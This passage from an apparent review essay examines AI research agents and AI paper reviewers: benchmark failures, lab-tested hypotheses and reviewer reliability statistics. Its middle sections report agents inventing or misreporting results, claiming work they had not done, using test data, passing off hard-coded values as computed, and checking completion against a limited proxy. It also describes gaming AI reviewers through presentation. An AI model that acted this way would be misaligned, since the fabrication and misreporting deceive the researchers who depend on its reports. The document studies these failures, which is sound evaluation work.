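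In the TabPFN project, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked better than existing methods, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that these signals fail, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a detector that did not use the model's internals, but Nguyen found that it largely repeated earlier work. The detector's accuracy score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

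The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote code that reproduced their results. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why projects with reasonable starting ideas produced such weak papers. They identified five recurring failures:

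1. The agents misjudged the standard for a publishable paper. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
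3. They did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then kept to its negative conclusion although more than 100 hours remained.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.
5. They stopped following instructions. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

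Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent's experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new, although it did find and use a dataset with a real change over time or place. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final paper. The repeat makes it less likely that the failures came only from Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw, but it tested only one of the two questions, and they give no review scores for the resulting paper.

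### No significant reward hacking

Kirgis and colleagues also checked the agents' code and the record of their model calls for reward hacking. They found no case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting data or experiments to make its conclusion more compelling. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

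This is better than most colleagues expected. In a survey before the experiment, 7 of 11 predicted p-hacking or selective reporting. However, the definition of reward hacking was narrow. Africa suspected that the Personas agent made some of its choices after seeing results, and the agent's own reviewer called its traits "the friendliest possible case". Such choices can make a finding look stronger without hiding any data. Some of the researchers' collaborators also argued that settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because it let the agent finish a paper without answering the question.

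### How much two rejected papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample. In the survey, the median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate and the two projects were independent, both papers would be rejected 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the rejections alone are little evidence against the forecast. The reviews are more informative because the reviewers judged both papers to be far below the standard and gave specific reasons. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the failures were consistent across their runs, including two pilots, and plan to test more papers and newer models.

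The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A blind reviewer might not have held this against the paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but think the papers were too poor for it to have changed the outcome. They published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, although they withheld one agent's paper and detailed logs because the original study was still unpublished.

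The AI reviews offer some support, since they raised many of the same flaws. But Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test the AI reviewers on, so the reviewers might have rejected any paper. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts. A better check would be to give independent experts the agent's paper and a human paper on the same question, without revealing who wrote which.

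The researchers could have been biased too. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, had co-written the original TabPFN paper. Some core team members were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclosed this, surveyed colleagues with different expectations before the experiment, and recorded their disagreements about why the failures occurred. Some colleagues blamed a lack of creativity, and others blamed faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early belief.

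In both projects, people had already chosen the question. The TabPFN instructions also required a detector that exploited features specific to this type of model, and did not allow the agent to abandon the question as unpromising. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have encouraged the negative paper, but argue that the set-up is still realistic because many forecasts of faster AI research assume that scientists will hand a chosen project to an agent and judge the result.

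The agents failed to write a good paper even though they were given the question, and a good paper would not have shown that they could find a question worth asking. First Proof does not test this ability either. Its organisers consider forming interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but as of June they had no concrete proposal for testing these skills.

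The results also depend on the models and the time allowed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have successors, and the agents had six days, far less than the original authors spent on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the Opus agents left much of their budgets unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number. This is reasonable for those agents, but a newer model might use the extra time better.

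## Questions nobody has answered yet

For most research questions, no expert has an unpublished answer to compare with the agent's. A grader can still check conditions that any good answer must meet, such as whether the code does what the paper describes. A paper that fails one of these conditions is inadequate, but one that meets them all can still be wrong. New evidence, such as a laboratory experiment, can show whether the conclusion is true, but it takes longer and costs more to get.

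### Into the Unknown

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, built a benchmark from necessary conditions. It works as follows:

1. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science, and an agent can do all the experiments in code.
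2. The scientists described what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned this into a task description and two rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits.
3. The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the task description, which states every condition in the rubrics. It has internet access and no time limit, and the researchers relaunch it up to five times so that it can improve its work.
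4. The agent submits a paper, its code and its logs.
5. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, grades each condition four times. The condition counts as met if at least three of the four gradings pass it.

Some of the directions require a better method, but about half are exploratory. One of these is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For a question like this, the agent has to work out which experiment would answer it and has no single number to improve.

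The integrity rubric covers faults that make a paper untrustworthy whatever it reports, such as results that don't trace to the logs. The other rubric is specific to the research direction and covers both the required files and the scientist's conditions for success. Together they form three gates:

- Integrity: the submission meets every condition in the integrity rubric.
- Completeness: it contains everything the task description requires, such as training logs.
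- Sufficiency: it meets all of the scientist's conditions for success.

For each gate *k*, let *p*ₖ be the share of its conditions that the submission meets. Then

Gₖ = 1 if *p*ₖ = 1, and 0 otherwise

V = G₁ × G₂ × G₃

An agent's score is the share of its submissions that are valid, and a submission is valid if V is 1. A paper that meets all 12 integrity conditions, seven of the eight completeness conditions and all ten sufficiency conditions has met 29 of 30 conditions, but the missed completeness condition sets its second gate to 0, so V is 0 and the paper is invalid.

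### No valid submissions

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the integrity gate. Each of the last two columns in the table shows how many submissions out of 15 passed integrity, completeness and sufficiency, in that order.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Direction conditions met | Passed each gate (all conditions) | Passed each gate (at least 90%) |
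|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11, 1, 0 | 13, 8, 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4, 0, 0 | 9, 4, 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6, 0, 0 | 9, 1, 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
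| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Open cheating was much rarer. The agent used test data during development in 23 submissions and presented hard-coded values as computed results in two. The count of 114 also depends partly on the judge, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a different AI judge passed twice as many submissions in a sample of 30.

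Almost every submission (128) had missing or inadequate versions of required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a log for each random seed. Eighty-three submissions missed the scientific targets.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to find out why. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as evidence that it had met a broader requirement. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. It then checked for completeness against the launch script instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. In 34 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement, but noted this or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues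 similarly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

### Is all-or-nothing grading too harsh?

All-or-nothing grading hides large differences between agents. Astra met 84% of the direction conditions and GLM-5.3 met 44%, but both scored zero. The standard is also very hard to meet when there are many conditions, as Qiushi Engine's results on AstaBench showed.

However, a more lenient rule would not have changed the overall result much. Lee and colleagues also counted how many submissions met at least 90% of the conditions at each gate. They give these counts for each gate separately, but the number of an agent's submissions that passed all three gates can't be higher than the number that passed its hardest gate. So at most four submissions from Astra, three from Opus 5.5 and one from Sol, or 8 of 135 (6%), could have passed all three under this rule.

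The 90% rule also works poorly for integrity, because on a rubric with 20 conditions it would pass a paper with two fabricated results. A better compromise would keep the integrity gate strict and relax only the other two gates. The upper limit would still be eight submissions.

A missing log file and a false claim can fail different gates, but either one alone makes V zero. The false claim is more serious because nothing warns a reader who trusts it, whereas a reader can see that a log is missing, and the agent can often produce a new one by running the code again. Still, agents knew in advance which records they had to supply, and a missing record can hide a false claim. A journal editor would probably reject a paper for a false claim but send it back for a missing log. A benchmark could similarly give the agent one chance to supply the missing records.

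The integrity gate does not separate these cases cleanly, because a submission can fail just because the judge cannot trace a result. Lee and colleagues describe all 114 failing submissions as "not honest", which goes too far. Their seven categories of violation account for at most two of Astra's four failures. The others may have failed because their four gradings split two to two, which counts as a failure.

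Nobody knows whether the sufficiency gate's targets are achievable. Experts completed every PaperBenchX task before an agent attempted it, but nobody has carried out these 15 follow-ups, so there is no human score to compare with the result of 0 out of 135. If a target is impossible, an agent that demonstrates this and reports it honestly could still fail. In one submission, Sol's method beat the baseline on part of the data but not on the full dataset, and it missed its efficiency target. Sol reported these shortfalls in the paper. Lee and colleagues object that Sol stopped trying, which is a fair criticism of an agent with no time limit. But the success conditions could also specify what evidence is enough to conclude that a direction doesn't work.

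### What the conditions leave out

Lee and colleagues tested how much of an expert's judgment the rubrics capture. They gave the original authors three AI-written papers each, without naming the agent that wrote each one, and collected their criticisms. The rubrics addressed all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal and 94% of the 133 major weaknesses that the experts would have raised as reviewers. They addressed only 75% of the 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact.

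Some criticisms are hard to turn into rubric items. One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this, and the AI judge passed both because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The expert thought these comparisons did not explain the choice of method.

This study tests whether the rubrics catch faults in weak papers. It can't show whether an expert would be satisfied with a paper that met every condition, because no such paper exists yet. A rubric can also miss an error that its author didn't anticipate. In the kidney example, it would catch the batch effect only if it required the laboratory to process patient and healthy samples together.

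### Laboratory confirmation

An experiment can expose an error that nobody thought to look for. But *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas checking a candidate solution in mathematics can take almost no time or money. Laboratories therefore test only a few of an agent's hypotheses, and people usually choose which ones.

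*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which AI agents generate hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. The team used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates for testing, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

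In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring. It suggested three types of protein that regulate gene activity as drug targets. The researchers tested drugs that act on these targets in organoids, small clusters of liver tissue grown from stem cells. They added each drug at the same time as a substance that causes scarring. Drugs against two of the three targets prevented the scarring without harming the cells.

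Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposes experiments and analyses the results. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted it with the name of an eye disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. Robin proposed looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye absorb and digest waste, and listed 30 candidates. People tested the top five and gave Robin the data. It picked out a compound called Y-27632, then proposed more drugs. People tested ten of these, and the most effective was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma.

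| Test | Tested | Confirmed in the laboratory | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, 30 top candidates | 5 drugs | 3 | non-leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | 3 drugs | 1 | non-leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 targets | 2 | organoids without the drug |
| Robin, first round | 5 drugs | Y-27632 singled out | solvent only |
| Robin, second round | 10 drugs | ripasudil singled out | solvent only |

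Even these simple counts are not entirely certain. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people tested ten drugs in the first round, not five. One hit would then be a 10% rate instead of 20%.

### What the controls show

The results for KIRA6 show why the control matters. Its potency is measured as the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, so a lower number means a more potent drug. That concentration was 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells, KG-1a, and 180 in the non-leukaemia cells. This 18-fold difference suggests that a dose could harm the cancer while sparing healthy cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, 5 to 10 times as much as the non-leukaemia cells. KIRA6 therefore counts as a hit mainly because of one cell line. The limited effect reported for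 the two failed drugs was in the line where KIRA6 was weakest.

In the 2025 preprint on Robin, the agent's analysis showed that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake 7.5-fold compared with the solvent, while a human analysis of the experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. A later account of the study puts Robin's estimate at 1.89-fold, close to the human one. The analyses agree that the drug worked.

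Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment, in which Y-27632 tripled the activity of a gene that helps cells remove fat. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that any drug that increases uptake might do the same. Testing this would require another such drug as a control, because a comparison with solvent alone can't show whether the effect is specific to Y-27632.

Success in cells is also only an early step towards a treatment. Binimetinib was one of the three successful drugs from Co-Scientist's first leukaemia list, and it inhibited three of the four leukaemia lines at very low concentrations. But in an earlier clinical trial, it had shown limited benefit in patients whose leukaemia had resisted or returned after extensive treatment. Gottweis and colleagues respond that Co-Scientist proposed the drug for patients who have not yet been treated. Yet in the same paper they also present a Co-Scientist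 analysis that recommends binimetinib for frail patients who have already had extensive treatment, a group much closer to the one in the trial.

### A hit rate needs a comparison

A solvent control shows whether a drug works, but not whether the agent was good at choosing drugs. That requires knowing how often drugs chosen another way would work in the same experiment.

Suppose an agent suggests ten drugs and three succeed. If three in ten drugs also succeed in standard screening, ten drugs picked at random would do at least as well 62% of the time, so the agent's result is no evidence of skill. If only one drug in 100 succeeds in screening, ten random drugs would produce three or more successes about once in 9,000 attempts, so the agent's result would be strong evidence of skill.

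The same applies to Co-Scientist's three hits from five drugs tested for leukaemia. If 30% of candidate drugs worked, five chosen at random would do at least as well 16% of the time, but if only 10% worked, this would fall to 0.9%. The tests on non-leukaemia cells don't show which rate is right, because they measure only whether a drug is selective. The result also reflects the skill of the oncologists who chose the five drugs from the list of 30. To find out whether Co-Scientist's ranking was useful, the team would have had to test some low-ranked drugs too.

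The liver study included a human comparison. Gary Peltz, one of its authors, chose two other targets from the literature, and neither worked, while two of Co-Scientist's three targets did. With so few targets, the difference could be chance. If the two working targets were a random pair from the five, both would be Co-Scientist's 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs consist only of its targets. Its targets also had more chances to succeed, because the researchers tested five drugs against them and only one against each of Peltz's.

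An older study gives a rough base rate for Robin. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, tested a standard library of 1,600 compounds for their effect on the same process in the same type of eye cell. They confirmed two that increased it, or one in 800. Even one hit in ten would be about 80 times that rate.

The two studies differ in ways that make this ratio unreliable. Schreiter and colleagues measured the uptake of real debris from light-sensing cells, whereas Robin's team used fluorescent beads because they were easier to obtain. The teams also defined a hit differently. Schreiter and colleagues required a large effect in at least two of four runs and then repeated the test. They excluded three compounds whose own fluorescence could have looked like increased uptake, and two whose effect did not recur. Among 1,093 samples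 with only solvent, two crossed the threshold by chance. At that rate, a single run of 1,600 compounds with no real effect would produce about three false hits.

A random library is also too easy a comparison for an agent that reads the literature. Robin's first five candidates included MFGE8, a protein known to trigger this process, which Schreiter and colleagues had used as part of their positive control. Robin had also found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps such cells, and a scientist with a search engine might have found both MFGE8 and that paper.

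A fairer test would mix the agent's suggestions with drugs chosen by experts and drugs drawn at random from the same library. The people running and analysing the experiment would not know which drugs came from which source. This would take far more tests than either team ran. If 30% of the agent's drugs worked and 10% of the experts' did, the experiment would need about 62 drugs from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

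### Disputes over earlier work

Laboratory tests can confirm that a drug works, but not that the idea is new. In Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics describes the liver drugs as well established treatments for scarring and adds, "There is nothing new here." Google DeepMind (2026) counters that only a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to liver scarring. The drug may be a useful find, but those papers confirm that the link was already in the literature.

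The claim for Robin is narrower and holds up better. Researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, for the wet form of the disease. Y-27632 is also a ROCK inhibitor, so once it had worked, ripasudil was a natural next candidate. Ghareeb and colleagues claim only that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the dry form because of their effect on waste removal. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, who co-led the work, says that when people call the idea obvious in retrospect, he takes it as a sign that they believe it. In a 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues add a less familiar candidate, KL001, which affects the cells' daily rhythm. To their knowledge, nobody had proposed that mechanism before.

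Earlier evidence makes a hypothesis more likely to succeed and less likely to be new. Co-Scientist's results for leukaemia fit this pattern, with three hits in five when earlier evidence was allowed and one in three when it was not, although the numbers are too small to confirm it. Even KIRA6 was only partly new, since researchers had already explored its target in this type of leukaemia, though not with this drug, and Co-Scientist itself rated the idea moderately novel. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how much was already known about each candidate.

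### Forecasts registered before the experiment

Evaluators can test an agent without extra laboratory work by having it predict the results of experiments that a laboratory already plans to run. Before each experiment, the agent records the probability that the experiment will succeed. Experts can do the same, so evaluators can compare their predictions directly with the agent's.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

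Brier score = average of (forecast - outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 drugs and ten work. Forecasting the base rate of 10% for every drug scores 0.09. An agent gives ten drugs a 50% chance, and five of them work. It gives the other 90 a 5% chance, and five of those work. The agent scores 0.072, so its forecasts contain information that the base rate doesn't provide. Unlike a hit rate, this score uses all 100 experiments, including those on drugs that the agent would never have recommended.

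Registered forecasts could also settle whether a finding was obvious. If eye researchers had given ripasudil a 5% chance of working before the test, nobody could reasonably call its success obvious in retrospect, whereas if they had given it 80%, they would have learned little from its success.

Kirgis and colleagues used this method with human forecasters to study agents. They collected predictions from twelve coauthors before running their two research projects and later published the responses. Reviewers rejected both papers, so the median forecast of a 30% chance of acceptance has a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Two papers are far too few to tell who forecasts well. The survey was more useful as a record of what people expected, because it showed that the absence of significant reward hacking was a surprise.

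A forecaster has to specify the measurement, the threshold and the analysis in advance, or it may be unclear whether the forecast was right. For example, a prediction that ripasudil would at least double the cells' uptake would have been right according to Robin's analysis in the preprint but wrong according to the human analysis.

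## How reliable human reviewers and AI judges are

Most verdicts on agent-written papers come from a person or a language model that reads the paper, and few of the papers get a laboratory test. These verdicts can vary randomly on the same paper, and they can also be biased in one direction. Averaging several reviews reduces the random error but not the bias. Repeating a review reveals only the random error, so detecting bias takes an outside standard, such as the result of running the paper's code.

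### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has measured the random error in its own reviewing twice. In 2014 and again in 2021, its chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the counts:

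| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after the first reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Split decisions, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021, the two committees each accepted 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They disagreed less often than that, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. The committees agreed least on which papers deserved a talk or other special mention. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, with only three papers on both lists.

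Some of these splits concern borderline papers. The share of split decisions fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted neighbouring verdicts as agreement in cases where the committee had marked its decision as changeable.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to differences of opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, shared quality accounted for 1.28 units of variance and personal opinion for 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. If those opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, so the committees disagreed more than the model implies.

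Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept the papers with the most references, and so agree perfectly. To compare review scores with an outside standard, they checked how often each paper had been cited seven years later. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but there was no significant correlation among accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if the conclusion holds, a clear rejection of an agent's paper is more informative than an acceptance.

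### One acceptance at a workshop

In 2025 Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the top-scoring manuscript if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start.

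The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, three typical submissions have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance and a 22% chance of one or none. The AI Scientist's one acceptance in three therefore shows that it can write a paper that passes for an ordinary workshop paper, but is no evidence that it does so as often as people do. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

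People also chose which manuscripts to submit. The system had produced 161 ideas and 37 complete drafts, and the team picked three drafts with working code, correct formatting and ideas that suited the workshop. The system would have written the same three papers without this filter, as Yamada and colleagues point out, but someone would then have had to find them among the other 34, and nobody knows how the reviewers would have rated those.

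Because reviewing is noisy, an acceptance is weak evidence of quality unless the developer also reports the rejections. Suppose a developer has ten papers that NeurIPS rejected, and each has a 14.9% chance of acceptance by a new committee. There is an 80% chance that at least one will be accepted (1 - 0.851^10). An announcement that mentioned only the acceptance would look like proof of quality, even though all ten papers had been rejected once and most had been rejected twice. Yamada and colleagues disclosed all three outcomes and the number of drafts, so readers can work out the success rate.

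### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

If a conference accepts 30% of its papers, a reviewer who rejects everything without reading it will match 70% of the decisions. Plain accuracy is therefore misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Balanced accuracy gives both verdicts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers the reviewer accepts + share of rejected papers the reviewer rejects) / 2

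The reviewer who rejects everything scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Cohen's kappa instead subtracts the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Chance agreement between two sets of decisions depends on the acceptance rate in each. If a conference accepts 30% of papers and a reviewer rejects all of them, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The observed agreement is also 0.7, so kappa is 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

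Excluding withdrawn papers, the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on 561 of 764 papers, or 73.4%. A reviewer who rejected everything would have agreed with the first committee on 73.0%. The committees do better than that reviewer on balanced accuracy and kappa, where rejecting everything would score 50% and 0. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second accepted 48% of the papers it should have accepted and rejected 83% of those it should have rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. With the roles reversed, balanced accuracy is 66%, and kappa is 0.31 either way.

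### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The AI Scientist's built-in judge writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. The judge's balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. Because the judge's model, OpenAI's o4-mini, might have been trained on some of the ICLR decisions, the researchers also tested the judge on papers from 2025, where it scored 66%. Neither result differs significantly from the human one. An earlier version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), scored 65% on 500 papers.

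The similar totals hide opposite errors:

| | People, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Plain accuracy of rejecting everything | 73% | 65% | 56% |
| Rejected papers that the reviewer accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that the reviewer rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

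On the older papers, the automated reviewer accepted about 58%, while the conference had accepted 35%. This leniency matters more when good papers are rare, as they may be among an agent's drafts. If ten of 100 drafts were good, the automated reviewer would, at these error rates, accept about eight of them and 40 of the other 90, so only 17% of the papers it accepted would be good. A human committee would accept about five of the good drafts and 15 of the others, so 24% of its accepted papers would be good. With error rates this high, neither the automated reviewer nor a human committee should be the only check on a single paper.

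The comparison with people is also inexact because the two figures come from different conferences. If one conference received more papers that were obviously good or bad, its decisions would be easier to match. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this but say no conference offers both a recent two-committee experiment and public decisions on every paper. There is some evidence that the conferences are similarly noisy, since *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated two committees from ICLR's review data and got about the same share of split decisions for 2021 as NeurIPS measured that year. However, counting the 118 withdrawn NeurIPS papers as agreed rejections would raise the human figure to 67% or 68% and remove most of the automated reviewer's lead. The safest reading is that the automated reviewer did not match a conference's decisions very well, but did about as well as a second committee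 would.

Its threshold for acceptance also depends heavily on the prompt and the model. The share of rejected papers that it accepted fell from 45% to 18% when Yamada and colleagues told it to reject papers if unsure, and rose to 88% when they told it to accept if unsure. *GUIDE* (2025) ran the 2024 version with three other models on papers from ICLR 2025, where the true acceptance rate was 31.7%. One model accepted 17% of the papers, another 69% and the third 85%. An acceptance rate from such a judge can therefore be interpreted only if the model and the prompt are known.

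The same problem arose with the workshop papers. The automated reviewer rejected all three with its usual instructions. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, the reviewer accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. That is encouraging, but picking one paper at random would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

### Judges that agree with one another

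AI judges tend to have less random error than people. In *APRES* (2026), committees of AI reviewers disagreed with one another less often than the human NeurIPS committees had, especially when their models came from the same family. But a judge with little random error can still have a large bias. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge tested on customer-service tasks agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring 56.2% of the time.

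Different models can also share a bias. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and AI judges compare literature reviews written by agents. Two judges from different developers agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality they rated, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so differences in taste alone can't explain the judges' errors. The paper suggests that AI judges share a preference for fluent, well-formatted text and pay too little attention to whether the cited papers support the claims. Averaging over more judges with the same bias would give steadier results, but not more accurate ones.

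Two smaller studies are more favourable. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The best three AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because an average of two people is steadier than one person's scores. If a judge agreed equally well with both experts, its correlation with either one would be about 0.45 to 0.52. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of reports that AI agents had written about their own experiments. An AI judge agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts, more often than two experts agreed with each other, though with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. Both teams also used AI judges to evaluate their own systems,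 so they had an interest in finding the judges reliable.

A much larger study found less agreement. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers, and AI judges' ratings agreed only weakly with theirs. Giving the judges access to the literature, or telling them to act as scientists, helped little. Training a small model on the scientists' ratings helped more, and brought it close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. So part of the disagreement seems to come from using uncalibrated judges. More training on expert ratings may reduce it, but would also teach the judges any biases the experts have.

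### Scores that rise with presentation

A judge of research should give two papers with the same methods and results roughly the same score. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only a paper's presentation raised its AI review score by an average of 1.21 points out of 10.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that such a rise in score doesn't by itself show manipulation, because it could also come from clearer writing, which a reviewer may fairly reward. Either way, the score is a poor measure of whether the results are true. They add that a fixed set of test papers can make an AI reviewer look more reliable than it is, because in practice authors can see its reviews and adapt to them.

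Yamada and colleagues found that the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers by The AI Scientist when the system used newer models. Comparing averages over many papers removes most of the random error, but newer models probably also write better, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect presentation instead of research.

### The case against untested automation

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that current AI systems should not write conference reviews. It sets two minimum conditions for any system that does. The system must preserve the variety of opinion among reviewers, and authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving the science. Baumann and colleagues found that current systems fail both conditions. They tested the second with an automatic rewrite, which raised AI scores by 0.45 points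 on average.

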